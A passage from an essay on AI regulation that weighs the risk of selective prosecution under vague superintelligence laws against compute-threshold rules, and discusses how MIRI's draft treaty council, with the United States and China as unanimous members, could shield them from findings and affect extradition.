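The fear of selective prosecution is better founded. CoinGeek describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would punish trade in AI products with China by up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the Sanders bill. Hawley's offence depends on a product's nationality, not on how dangerous it is. A vague definition of superintelligence would let a government do something similar under a safety law, charging a foreign competitor or a company that had fallen out with the president while leaving others alone. A computing limit leaves less room for this, because prosecutors would have to explain why they had ignored someone else's larger training run.

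The same problem would arise between states. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that approves inspections and rules on violations, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. Either could therefore block a finding against itself, while a developer in Brazil or India would have no such protection. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft puts the same training limits on its most powerful members as on everyone else. But if those two governments also controlled the evidence that national courts relied on, other countries would have good reason to refuse extradition.
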